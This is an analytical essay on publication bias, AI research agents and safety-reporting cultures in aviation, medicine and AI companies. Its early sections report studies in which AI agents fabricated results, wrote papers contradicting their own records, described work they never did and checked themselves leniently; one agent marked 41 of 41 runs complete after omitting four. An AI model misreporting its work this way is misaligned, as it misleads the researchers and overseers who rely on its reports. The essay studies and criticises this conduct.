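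Six researchers checked FabScore's 144 flags in 30 papers and confirmed 142, but didn't search for fabrications it had missed. It probably missed many, because the researchers confirmed 270 fabrications that another coding agent found in the same papers. AI reviewers, which mostly read the text and not the code, missed more than 85 per cent of the fabrications that FabScore found in the conference papers.

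### Fifteen open research problems

Newer agents also fail such checks, though the best fail less often. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to 15 of their own papers and to set the conditions each follow-up must meet. Nine agents attempted all 15 follow-ups, with the conditions in their instructions and no time limit. None of the 135 papers they produced met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were that the paper did not match the code (90 papers), its numbers contradicted the records (85), and it described work the agent had never done (68).

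The check was strict, since a paper failed if it broke any one of about 18 rules. But if papers had needed to satisfy just 90 per cent of the rules, still only 31 would have passed, up from 21. GPT-6-Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6-Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. None of the other six agents' papers passed.

GPT-6-Astra was also the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to regrade 30 of the papers, twice as many passed, so the figure of 114 would probably be lower with a different judge. The ranking of OpenAI's agents, Anthropic's agents and the open-weight agents did not change.

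Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. One paper gave a result of 0.1000, a value that occurs 24 times in the agent's files but never as the result the paper's sentence describes. Such mix-ups mislead readers but, unlike selecting lucky runs, do not necessarily favour the new method.

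The agents' own checks caught few of these problems. Lee and colleagues examined the working records of 64 submissions and found lenient self-checking in 58. In one submission, Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its list of runs, then checked its work against the same list, and the check showed 41 of 41 runs complete.

In another case, GPT-5.6-Sol recorded that its method had missed its targets and wrote the paper about the shortfall. Lee and colleagues count this as giving up too early, which is fair because the scientist had asked for a method that worked. But an honest negative paper also has to start by acknowledging that the method missed its targets. If developers train agents to continue until they meet a target, the agents will have more chances to meet it by luck.

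### Whether a positive literature makes agents worse

Agents learn from published papers and search them for ideas, so if failures go unpublished, agents might be too optimistic about what works. *Dead Science Walking* measures this distortion as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, it uses 92 per cent and 36 per cent, a gap of 56 points. An agent that finds mainly the earlier, positive papers could propose an idea that later replications have undermined.

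The paper argues that agents would worsen the distortion, because searches favour supporting papers, summaries drop caveats and automated reviewers favour confident claims. It assigns these steps multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined amplification of 2.18 times. Other studies have documented each kind of bias, but the multipliers are rough assumptions that nobody has measured in a working agent.

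*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* cites more direct evidence from a narrow task. Toniato and colleagues predicted the outcomes of chemical reactions more accurately when they included failed reactions in a language model's training data. The paper infers that the scientific literature makes language models overestimate how often experiments succeed. One of its proposed experiments would test this by giving models the starting details of 200 to 500 completed clinical trials and comparing their predictions with the outcomes.

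Better training data alone would not stop the selection that Luo and colleagues found. Their task was new to the models, and the selection step had access to the test results regardless of what the models were trained on.

### Publishing every run

Agents could also make it easier to report failed experiments. Software can record the code, settings, seed and score of every run with little extra effort, whereas a student has to remember her failed runs and write them up. If researchers published these logs, readers could see how many attempts it took to get a result, and other groups could search the failures before starting a project. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, for example, describes four ideas tried with agents, three of which failed, and its researchers released all the prompts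 and outputs. Only the successful idea became a conference paper.

The agent should not keep its own log. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the instructions required files and records such as training logs for each seed and a list of attempts, but these were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions. The software that runs the agent could record everything automatically. Even then, a researcher could start the same agent ten times and publish only the log of the best session. Someone else, such as the company that provides the model, would have to count the sessions to reveal the other nine.

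Logs are also too long for most reviewers to read, so checking them requires software. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that simply searching for a number anywhere in an agent's files would accept 87 to 95 per cent of misattributed numbers. Their own program also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels in the file. People agreed with 78 of its 85 confirmations, but it could confirm only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were genuine too. A number the program can't trace therefore needs further checking but isn't evidence of misconduct.

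Frontier developers now use agents for their own research, and outside reviewers may never see the results. Suppose a developer asks an agent to improve a safeguard against dangerous requests. The agent tries 30 versions on the same 200 requests and reports the best score. If every version really blocks 90 per cent of such requests and their errors are independent, the reported score will be about 94 per cent on average. The developer would think that 6 per cent of dangerous requests get through when the true figure is 10 per cent. The developer can avoid this error more easily than an outside reader could, because it controls the logs and can test the chosen version once on requests that the agent has never seen.

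## What safety models require of reporting and learning

If a developer overestimates a safeguard in this way, someone has to notice the mistake and tell a person who can act on it. The developer then has to change how it tests safeguards. Safety researchers have studied how organisations manage this, mostly in aviation, nuclear power and medicine.

### Reason's informed culture

In *Achieving a safe culture* (1998), the psychologist James Reason started from the problem that very safe industries have too few accidents to learn from. He put the rate in commercial aviation at about one fatal accident per million departures. An airline with 100,000 departures a year would expect one every ten years and would have a 90 per cent chance of avoiding one in any given year. If its risk tripled, that chance would still be 74 per cent, so its managers can conclude very little from a year without a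 fatal accident.

Near misses and small errors are much more common than accidents. James Reason pictures an organisation's safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, with holes that open, close and move. An accident happens only when the holes in every slice line up. Suppose an operation has four independent safeguards and each fails one time in ten. All four will fail together about once in 10,000 operations, but at least one will fail in about 3,400 of them. Each of those failures is a chance to find a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Reason worried about culture because it affects every safeguard at once. If careless habits double each failure rate to one in five, accidents become 16 times as common.

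*Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (Reason, 1997) describes an informed culture as one in which the people who manage and operate an organisation have current knowledge of what determines its safety. Such a culture has four parts. In a reporting culture, people readily report errors and near misses, including their own. A just culture has an agreed line between honest error, which the organisation does not punish, and reckless conduct, which it does. In a flexible culture, emergency decisions pass from senior managers to the people on the spot who know the task best. In a learning culture, the organisation draws the right conclusions from reports and is willing to make major reforms.

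People will not report if they expect unfair punishment, and they stop reporting if nothing seems to come of it. Without reports, an organisation has little to learn from. Reason cites O'Leary and Chappell, who designed two aviation reporting systems and listed what persuades people to use one. Their list includes confidentiality, a simple form, quick and useful feedback, and keeping the department that collects reports separate from the one that disciplines staff.

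Reason's cases show different parts of the model failing. Before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Soviet authorities released no information about nuclear accidents, even to people in the industry who needed it. Medvedev, a leading Soviet nuclear engineer, wrote that power stations had not told each other about accidents for 35 years. By contrast, London managers at Barings Bank noticed shortly before it collapsed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the Singapore office's accounts, but they kept putting more urgent work first.

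### Which errors deserve punishment

Reason rejects a complete amnesty, because staff usually know who the habitual rule-breakers are and lose respect for managers who ignore them. He shows where amnesty should end with examples partly from David Marx, a safety consultant. Three technicians inspect aircraft for cracks at night, and each misses a dangerous one. The first used a work stand and bright lights, as the airline required. The second could have done the same but walked underneath with a torch to save effort. The third also used a torch, but only because the stand was broken, there were no strong lights and the aircraft was about to leave.

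Neither the outcome nor the rule-breaking is enough to determine who deserves punishment, because the outcome was the same each time and the second and third technicians both broke the rules. Reason blames the second for taking a needless risk, but holds the company mainly responsible for the third's violation. Cases like the third may be common. Reason cites a survey of the nuclear power industry that traced some 60 per cent of human performance problems to inadequate or unworkable procedures.

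For harder cases, he recommends a substitution test devised by Johnston, an airline training captain. Managers and colleagues imagine someone with similar training and experience in the same situation, and ask whether that person would probably have acted differently. If not, punishment serves no purpose. But if every technician at the airline inspects aircraft by torchlight, the test will clear each of them, and the bad practice will continue unless managers also ask why everyone does it.

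### How organisations treat bad news

High-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear power plants, run hazardous operations with far fewer serious accidents than one might expect. In *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe identified five principles that these organisations follow, and gave most prominence to preoccupation with failure. Staff treat a small lapse as a possible symptom of a larger problem and distrust long runs of success. For example, a seaman on the carrier *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. His commanders diverted all the aircraft in the air to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day they commended him at a ceremony.

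The other principles concern what people do with such a report. They are reluctant to simplify, so they do not settle for the first convenient explanation. They are sensitive to operations, tracking what front-line staff actually do and not just what the plan says. They are committed to resilience, so they practise containing errors they failed to prevent. They defer to expertise, letting the person who knows most decide regardless of rank, much as in Reason's flexible culture.

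The sociologist Ron Westrum classified organisations by how information flows through them. *The case for change*, a study of aviation workers' wellbeing, summarises his three types as pathological organisations that hide information, bureaucratic ones that restrain it and generative ones that value it. Westrum's *A Typology of Organisational Cultures* (2004) describes how each type treats people who bring bad news. Managers in pathological organisations punish them and look for a scapegoat. Managers in bureaucratic organisations tend to neglect the news, especially if it falls outside their department, and respond to failure by working out who was at fault. Generative organisations train people to bring bad news, and they investigate the causes of failure.

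Westrum also listed six responses to a warning. Suppose a nurse reports that two drugs come in almost identical vials. Her managers could threaten her (suppression), keep her away from colleagues who might listen (encapsulation), or explain that the problem is less serious than it sounds (public relations). They could also separate the vials on her ward (local fix), separate them on every ward (global fix), or investigate why the hospital bought such similar vials (inquiry).

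The last step resembles what Chris Argyris and Donald Schön called double-loop learning in *Organizational Learning* (1978). In single-loop learning, people correct an action but keep the rule or aim behind it. Argyris compared this to a thermostat, which turns on the heating whenever a room falls below the set temperature. In double-loop learning, people also question the rule or aim, as when someone asks whether the thermostat is set to the right temperature. A hospital that tells its nurses to read labels more carefully has corrected an action, but it corrects a rule if it discovers and changes a policy of always buying the cheapest vials.

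Double-loop learning is harder partly because it questions a rule that somebody senior usually made. In *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991), Argyris added that successful professionals may be especially bad at it. The management consultants he studied had rarely failed at anything and became defensive when asked to examine their own part in a disappointing project.

### The US Aviation Safety Reporting System

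The best-known working example of a reporting system is in aviation. In December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport near Washington and hit a mountaintop. Everyone on board died. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines.

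The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme the following spring. Pilots had good reason to be wary of reporting their mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA decided the programme would work better if NASA received the reports, and NASA has run it since April 1976.

Anyone can report, including pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics. Of the 8,846 reports that NASA received in February 2026, 4,695 came from airline and air taxi pilots. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The analysts are pilots or retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA bars them from holding continuing jobs with the FAA or an airline.

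Suppose a pilot climbs above her assigned altitude by mistake and reports it to NASA. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets out the rules, the agency will not use her report in any enforcement action. It may still learn of the mistake in another way, for example from radar, and find that she broke a rule. But it will not fine her or suspend her licence if she meets these conditions:

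- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The event did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that she was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found her in violation in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within ten days of the event, or of when she knew or should have known about the violation.

The protection is weakest for the most serious events. NASA passes reports of accidents or crimes to the authorities with the names still attached. The waiver also excludes controllers who have a separate reporting programme.

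Each report has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details, which an analyst may use to phone her and clear up a point. NASA then date-stamps the strip and returns it to her without keeping a copy. The stamped strip is the proof she needs for the waiver. The analysts remove anything else that could identify the people involved, and NASA eventually destroys the original report. In 2021 the FAA stated that there had never been a breach of confidentiality under NASA's management. The drawback is that nobody can ask the reporter a new question years later.

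If a report describes a continuing hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can correct it. It has sent over 8,150 alerts from more than 2.3 million reports, or roughly one for every 280. After one alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, a representative replied that the airport would enlarge a painted cross and move it. NASA also puts selected reports in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter, so crews can learn from other people's mistakes. Reports contributed to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars pilots from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight. However, NASA has no authority to correct hazards itself.

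### When reports do not lead to change

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), a summary by federal accident investigators at the NTSB, reports that safety data had shown repeated close encounters between helicopters and airliners there. The FAA had not analysed the data sufficiently or acted in time.

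Washington Examiner's *NTSB* (2026), an account of the investigators' public meeting, reports that helicopters and airliners had come too close near the airport more than 15,200 times since 2021, including 85 near-collisions. The FAA mostly reviewed these incidents one at a time and asked whether someone had broken a rule. After a near-collision in 2013, a local working group had recommended moving the helicopter route, but the FAA never moved it. In places, the route allowed as little as 75 feet of vertical separation from landing aircraft.

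In Argyris and Schön's terms, the FAA was checking whether actions followed the rules, but the rules themselves were unsafe. A helicopter could follow its published route exactly and still pass just beneath an airliner.

The long record of safe flights probably also made the problem harder to see. Controllers often let helicopter pilots take responsibility for seeing and avoiding airliners. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that because the practice had worked repeatedly, a busy controller would have found it harder to notice when it was failing. Preoccupation with failure is meant to counter the confidence that repeated success creates.

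Reporting was also weaker than the large number of incidents suggests. An NTSB specialist told the meeting that air traffic staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports because they made a facility look bad. NASA's protected reporting channel evidently does not guarantee a just culture in every control tower. The NTSB asked for an independent review of the safety culture in the FAA's air traffic organisation and, in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*, also recommended that the army survey its helicopter pilots about what stops them from reporting.

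AIN's *Task Group* (2026) reports that safety gaps remained in the same airspace 21 months after the collision. Aviation also publishes its lessons less reliably than its reputation suggests. According to Airways, the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit, found that investigators had released final reports on only about 58 per cent of airline accidents from 2020 to 2024, and about 41 per cent of the fatal ones.

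### Why more reported errors can be a good sign

In the early 1990s, Amy Edmondson joined a study of drug errors in hospitals, expecting better nursing teams to make fewer of them. Investigators counted errors in eight units at two hospitals by reviewing patients' records and collecting reports from staff. *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) reports that the rates differed roughly tenfold between units, and that units whose nurses rated their managers and teamwork more highly had more recorded errors.

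Edmondson suspected that the better-led units were more willing to discuss mistakes, so investigators heard about more of them. A research assistant who did not know the error rates then observed the units and interviewed staff. The units he found more open tended to have higher recorded error rates. In the less open ones, nurses expected their managers to blame them for mistakes. With only eight units, other explanations remain possible. For example, a unit with sicker patients gives more drugs and so has more opportunities for error. But the study makes it hard to treat a low count of recorded errors as proof of safety.

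Counts of reported errors can be misleading. Suppose unit A makes 100 errors and reports 80 per cent of them, while unit B makes 200 and reports 20 per cent. The records show 80 errors for unit A and 40 for unit B, so the more dangerous unit looks twice as safe. A new manager in unit B then reduces the errors to 150 and persuades staff to report 60 per cent of them. The recorded count rises from 40 to 90, and an administrator who rewards low numbers will conclude that the manager has made things worse.

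The hospital can estimate the number of unreported errors if it has a second source of data. Suppose auditors examine patients' records and find 20 errors in each unit. If staff had reported 16 of the 20 in unit A, the reporting rate there is about 80 per cent, so the unit's 80 reports imply about 100 errors. If staff had reported only four of the 20 in unit B, its 40 reports imply about 200. This method works only if auditors are equally likely to find reported and unreported errors.

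Report counts in aviation have the same ambiguity. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, which covers a reporting programme for charter operators, treats a fall in reports as an encouraging sign that safety measures are working. The foundation also promises to watch for "Reporting Fatigue", which would also reduce reports. NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days of its system and 8,841 a month in 2023, but the danger of flying did not rise 22-fold. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, an unsigned reference article, warns against statistical claims based only on the number of reports.

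### Criticisms of the models

Much of the evidence for high-reliability theory comes from case studies of organisations that researchers had already judged reliable. Even if all of them hold frequent debriefings, a reader can't conclude that debriefings help without knowing how many unreliable organisations hold them too. Studies of disasters have the opposite problem because they start from failures. Investigators who search an organisation's files after an accident will usually find a warning that somebody ignored, but they rarely check how many similar warnings were not followed by an accident.

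It is also hard to measure how much reporting improves safety. *Safety Reporting and Honest Disclosure*, a chapter of Sidney Dekker's *Just Culture*, calls the belief that reporting leads to learning and learning to safety "almost an article of faith" and describes the systematic evidence for it as only modest. This is partly because nobody can count the accidents that a report prevented. Reason wrote in 1998 that the fatal accident rate in commercial aviation had been steady for 25 years, a period that includes the first two decades of NASA's reporting system. That figure shows no sign of a large effect, though the rate might have risen without the system as aviation changed, and the figure was not limited to the United States.

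Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer, disputes high-reliability theory more directly. In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), she and her colleagues argued that the theory confuses reliability with safety. A system can fail even when every part does what its designers specified, because the parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. Although the sensors and software had both met their specifications, investigators concluded that the software had probably interpreted a jolt from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines too early.

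Leveson and her colleagues also doubted that lessons from aircraft carriers or air traffic control apply widely, because those organisations had well-understood technology and years to refine their procedures. In a less familiar system, deferring to front-line experts can be dangerous, since each expert may make a sensible local decision without seeing how it affects the rest. Leveson instead proposes working out which constraints keep the whole system safe and designing it so that people and machines enforce them. Her approach still needs reports, because designers have to learn when a constraint is failing, but she does not expect a good reporting culture to make up for a bad design.

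These objections weaken the case for reporting less than they weaken the claim that five principles explain reliability. The TWA crew needed only the warning that another airline had given its own pilots, not a theory of organisations. The Washington collision supports Leveson, because the helicopter route was unsafe by design, but it also supports Reason, because people had reported the danger for years.

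### Safety requirements beside conference rules

Comparing a conference's rules with the safety models is useful because authors learn from those rules what they have to disclose. A conference does not run hazardous operations, though, so nobody should expect it to have an emergency plan. The right-hand column draws mainly on NeurIPS rules and describes what the conference asks for, though some researchers do more.

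| What the safety models require | What conference publishing asks for |
|---|---|
| People report errors and near misses, including their own (Reason) | Authors disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, but need not describe what failed |
| The organisation protects honest reporters and punishes recklessness (Reason) | Reviewers should reward openness about limitations, and sanctions mainly target misconduct |
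| Someone without power to punish receives the reports (NASA's system) | Authors disclose weaknesses to the reviewers who help decide whether to accept the paper |
| Staff treat small failures as warnings (Weick and Sutcliffe) | A paper about a negative result has to change how the field approaches an important question |
| People resist convenient explanations (Weick and Sutcliffe) | Claims should match the results, but authors may omit ablations |
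| The organisation contains and corrects errors quickly (Weick and Sutcliffe) | Authors may make minor changes for a short period after the conference |
| Bad news reaches everyone who needs it (Westrum, NASA's system) | A reproducibility track accepts failed reproductions but does not attach them to the original paper |
| The organisation changes faulty rules as well as faulty actions (Argyris and Schön) | Authors have no such duty, though organisers have revised their own rules on code, checklists and reproductions |

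## Whether research habits carry over into safety reporting

The gap between conference rules and safety models matters for AI companies only if researchers keep their publishing habits after joining one. The argument that they do, and that safety suffers as a result, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Frontier developers draw their staff and norms from machine learning research.
2. Inside a company, launches and the race to be first reward success, as conferences do.
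3. Safety reporting depends on the judgement of the same people.
4. Nothing else offsets their habits.
5. So the company will under-report its failures.

Researchers who leave out failures from settled habit will probably continue to do so at a company, but those who do it because reviewers reward success may stop once an employer or a law rewards something else. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) reports that after one journal began awarding badges for good practice, the share of its papers with public data rose from 3 to 39 per cent. This suggests that even a small reward can change researchers' behaviour, but it is only mildly encouraging because sharing data is easier than admitting a mistake.

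### Software engineers and blameless reviews

Frontier developers recruit from machine learning. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes rival companies as "hiring from the same small pool of researchers". A researcher who joins from a competitor is therefore unlikely to find the new employer's reporting habits strange.

Researchers are only part of the staff, though. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that sales and related work made up 31 per cent of advertised roles at Anthropic and 28 per cent at OpenAI. Advertisements don't show the makeup of a company's current staff, and salespeople rarely run safety tests. Engineers matter more here because software engineering has its own way of dealing with failure.

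After a serious fault, engineers at many companies write a postmortem, a record of what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. A blameless postmortem explains the causes without accusing anyone. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, traces the blameless approach to healthcare and aviation. Google's teams decide in advance which events require a postmortem, commonly downtime above a set threshold, any loss of data, or a fault that the monitoring software missed. Senior engineers check the draft, and the team then shares it widely inside the company. After one engineer's update took down a critical service for four minutes before he reversed it, colleagues gave him two bonuses and thousands of staff applauded him.

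This covers much of Reason's model, and Google itself trains frontier models. But the evidence that postmortems work is weak. Google credits them with reducing outages but gives no figures. In *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024), engineers at a large technology company discuss a failure that had affected millions of users. Configuration changes kept causing incidents there. The engineers had fixed the specific faults, but they were not sure the organisation had learned the general lesson. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) studied a national space research centre, a high-reliability organisation of the kind that should be best at learning from failure. It found that engineers' learning was often informal and ad hoc. They lacked time, documentation had gaps, and people left.

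Google's triggers are also mostly events that are hard to miss. If a bug makes a safeguard look better than it is, nothing crashes and no trigger fires. A developer could, for example, require a review whenever a safeguard fails more often in use than it did in testing, but somebody would still have to measure both rates carefully.

### Failed experiments inside a company

Suppose five teams at one company plan to try the same idea, each using $200,000 of computing. If the first team finds that the idea fails and spends two days writing this up, the company can save $800,000. A university researcher who does the same mostly saves money for strangers. A company therefore has a good reason to record failed experiments even if it publishes none of them, and those results may be hidden only from outsiders.

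A researcher's interests don't always match the company's. If her promotion depends on launches, she has little reason to spend two days on a failure unless her manager asks her to, and outsiders can't easily tell how often managers ask.

Companies have less commercial reason to record safety failures than other failures. A report that a training method failed saves the company money, while a report that a safeguard failed may delay a launch. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that competition encourages companies to advance capabilities at the expense of thorough safety work, though they cite other papers for this claim and do not measure the effect. Companies still have some commercial reason to report safety failures, because they lose money and customers if a product does serious harm.

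### Research errors and operational incidents

Kierans and colleagues point out that the companies themselves, or evaluators under contract to test the final products, do most of the safety checking of frontier models. One person's judgement then matters more for some problems than for others, because a wrong research result and an operational incident differ in who notices them, who is harmed and who needs to know.

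| | Wrong research result | Operational incident |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A faulty script makes a safeguard's score too high | A model deletes a customer's files |
| Who notices | Someone who checks the work, or nobody | The customer, an engineer on duty or monitoring software |
| Who is harmed | People who rely on the result, often much later | The customer, straight away |
| Who must be told | Everyone who relies on the result, including whoever approves launches | The customer, the engineers who can stop it and, where the law requires, an authority |

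The harm from a wrong result can be large but is hard to trace. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a 2010 economics paper that linked high public debt to slow growth. Some people argue that European governments used the paper to justify spending cuts. Researchers who later tried to repeat the analysis found missing data and calculation errors, and concluded that the countries followed no common trend. Governments might have cut spending anyway, so nobody can say how much harm the errors did.

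An error in a safety test can cause an incident. Suppose the faulty script in the table leaves out the hardest requests, which inflates the model's score. If the company launches the model because of that score, someone may get dangerous help that a better safeguard would have blocked. Until that happens, only people who can read the script can find the mistake. Research habits therefore matter, because a researcher who usually stops checking when the numbers look right will probably stop too early.

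Research habits matter less once a customer has lost her files, because she will complain however the engineers were trained. Managers and lawyers largely decide whether the company then tells anyone else. Many of them have never written a conference paper, so positive-results bias in research is a poor explanation if the company conceals the incident.

Near misses are more like research errors. If an engineer stops a model just before it deletes files, no customer complains, and other teams will hear about it only if the engineer or a colleague tells them.

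### Antidepressant trials in journals and at the regulator

Medicine offers a test of whether outside rules can offset a biased literature. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared journal articles on 12 drugs with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials positive, or 51 per cent, and journals published 37 of these. Of the other 36 trials, journals left out 22, published 11 in a way that the researchers thought conveyed success, and published only three as the FDA had judged them. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials, or 94 per cent, appeared positive. The drugs also looked 32 per cent more effective overall in the published trials than in the FDA's data.

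The study could not determine how much of this happened because drug companies and researchers withheld papers and how much because journals rejected them. But the companies had reported the same trials to the FDA, which requires the results of all such trials before it will approve a drug. The FDA also receives the plans before the trials start, so a company can't hide a trial or quietly change its main outcome.

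What companies disclosed depended on who was asking and what that reader could check, which is evidence against treating selective reporting as a fixed habit. An independent record also makes selective reporting much easier to detect. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examined 105 antidepressant trials and found that ten negative ones were published as positive, because the articles omitted unfavourable outcomes or swapped main outcomes with secondary ones. Readers could not have discovered this without the FDA's reviews. If a frontier developer runs 30 safety tests and publishes 20, outsiders usually have no such record of the other ten.

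Reporting later improved. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for four newer drugs. They found that 7 of 15 negative trials (47 per cent) had been published as negative, compared with 4 of 37 (11 per cent) for the older drugs by their count. In the meantime, leading journals had begun to require researchers to register trials before starting them, and a 2007 US law had required registration and reporting of results for many trials.

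The researchers think these rules probably played a major role, but acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity might have produced much of the improvement anyway. The comparison covers few drugs, and enforcement of the law was lax, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected. Some failures also stayed hidden. In a review article, employees of one drug's manufacturer referred to an unpublished negative trial only as "data on file".

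One of their earlier findings supports the worry about safety reporting. In the older trials, journal articles often described serious adverse events incompletely and in ways that didn't match the FDA's information. Articles that exaggerated benefits could therefore also understate harms, at least to readers without access to the FDA's files.

### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8 per cent). All the later trials had registered their main outcome in a public database before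 publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

Unpublished failures are unlikely to explain the fall. Researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, and hiding failures would have raised the share of successes anyway. Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier researchers had more freedom to measure many outcomes and present the best one as the main result. As evidence, they note that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. Without registration, almost half of the later trials could perhaps have reported a success.

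Because every later trial registered and no earlier one did, the data can't separate the effect of registration from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, so a new treatment had less room to help. The agency had also become more involved in designing and running trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show causation.

Their list of trials can be used to check another explanation for the fall. More of the earlier trials measured intermediate signs, such as blood pressure or artery width, which may be easier to improve than survival. By a rough sorting, seven of the 14 earlier trials that instead counted deaths, strokes, heart attacks and similar events found a benefit, compared with one of the 20 later ones listed. The kind of outcome therefore does not seem to account for the fall.

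For comparison, *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large medical trials (28 per cent) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Null results are common in large trials generally, and the 57 per cent before 2000 looks unusually high.

The two drug studies suggest that an advance commitment that someone else can check may reduce selective reporting, even if researchers' ambitions stay the same. An AI developer could make such a commitment by registering its safety tests and pass marks before it sees any scores. Both studies concern research results, so they are not evidence about whether a nurse or an engineer will report a near miss.

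### Anaesthesia

Anaesthetists began to study their near misses systematically in the 1970s, and in the late 1980s Australian anaesthetists set up a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme. In the same years, journals were giving doctors a distorted picture of drug trials. A field with a biased literature can therefore still have working incident reporting.

The example is weaker evidence on whether one person can keep research habits out of safety reporting. The anaesthetists who reported disconnected breathing tubes were mostly not the people who ran and published antidepressant trials, and the two groups had different interests. Anaesthesia also became much safer over these decades, but hospitals were introducing better monitors and training, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from reporting.

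Anaesthetists also get clearer warning of some errors than machine learning researchers do. When a breathing tube comes loose, the patient's oxygen level soon drops and an alarm sounds. But if a researcher's script accidentally drops the hardest test questions, the score goes up, and the error can be mistaken for a good result.

### Rules that protect people who report

According to The Information, the EU AI Act and SB 53, a California law, require protections for whistleblowers at AI companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws with such protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets. These protections help employees report problems they know about, but they don't help anyone find unnoticed errors.

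Some companies also have internal channels. Under OpenAI's safety framework, any employee can raise concerns about breaches of the framework, and the company promises to track and investigate them. Employees can also ask for a summary of test results and of the safety advisory group's advice on them, with limits for highly sensitive information, so people who had no part in running a test can also spot its weaknesses. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) nevertheless gave the framework only 25 per cent for its "speak-up culture", because the framework guarantees neither anonymity nor freedom from retaliation. The score rates the written framework and does not measure how managers treat people who speak up.

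Organizations may also follow formal procedures while staying silent about problems. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, which found that Japan's nuclear industry complied with formal procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster while its governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Kierans and colleagues therefore want AI companies to document how they weighed risks and why, since a record that someone completed a procedure shows little about what they chose to ignore.

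### What staff say about reporting mistakes

No published survey appears to cover how machine learning staff at universities or frontier developers report their own mistakes, and the closest studies are on other topics.

John and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 psychologists, and 67 per cent admitted to selective reporting. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) cites this figure and suggests that a similar survey would be easy to run in machine learning. For *REAL ML* (2022), Smith, Amershi and colleagues worked with 30 researchers in and around machine learning and found that the field lacks well-developed norms for discussing a study's limitations. Admitting that a method has limits is easier than admitting that an earlier result was wrong, so the study probably understates how hard it is to report errors.

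*GhostCite* (2026) asked respondents what they would do about faulty citations in other people's papers. If they found a suspicious or clearly fake reference in a published paper, 40 said they would check it privately and take no action (37 per cent of answers to that question). If they were reviewing a paper with one incorrect citation, 80 of 94 said they would at least mention it. Reviewers, unlike readers, have a duty to comment and a form for doing so. The two questions described different faults, and people don't always act as they say they would in a survey. Still, the answers fit the view that reporting depends heavily on a person's role, which an employer can change.

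Most of the evidence from AI companies comes from an advocacy group, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). *Call on AI Companies*, the post that launched its mid-2025 campaign, reported that five of the six companies it examined had not published their whistleblowing policies. AIWI's interviews with current and former staff suggested that many did not know, understand or trust their company's internal channels. One person quoted in the post expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation" for using them. People who agree to speak to a whistleblowing group may be more distrustful than their colleagues, and the post does not give the number of interviews.

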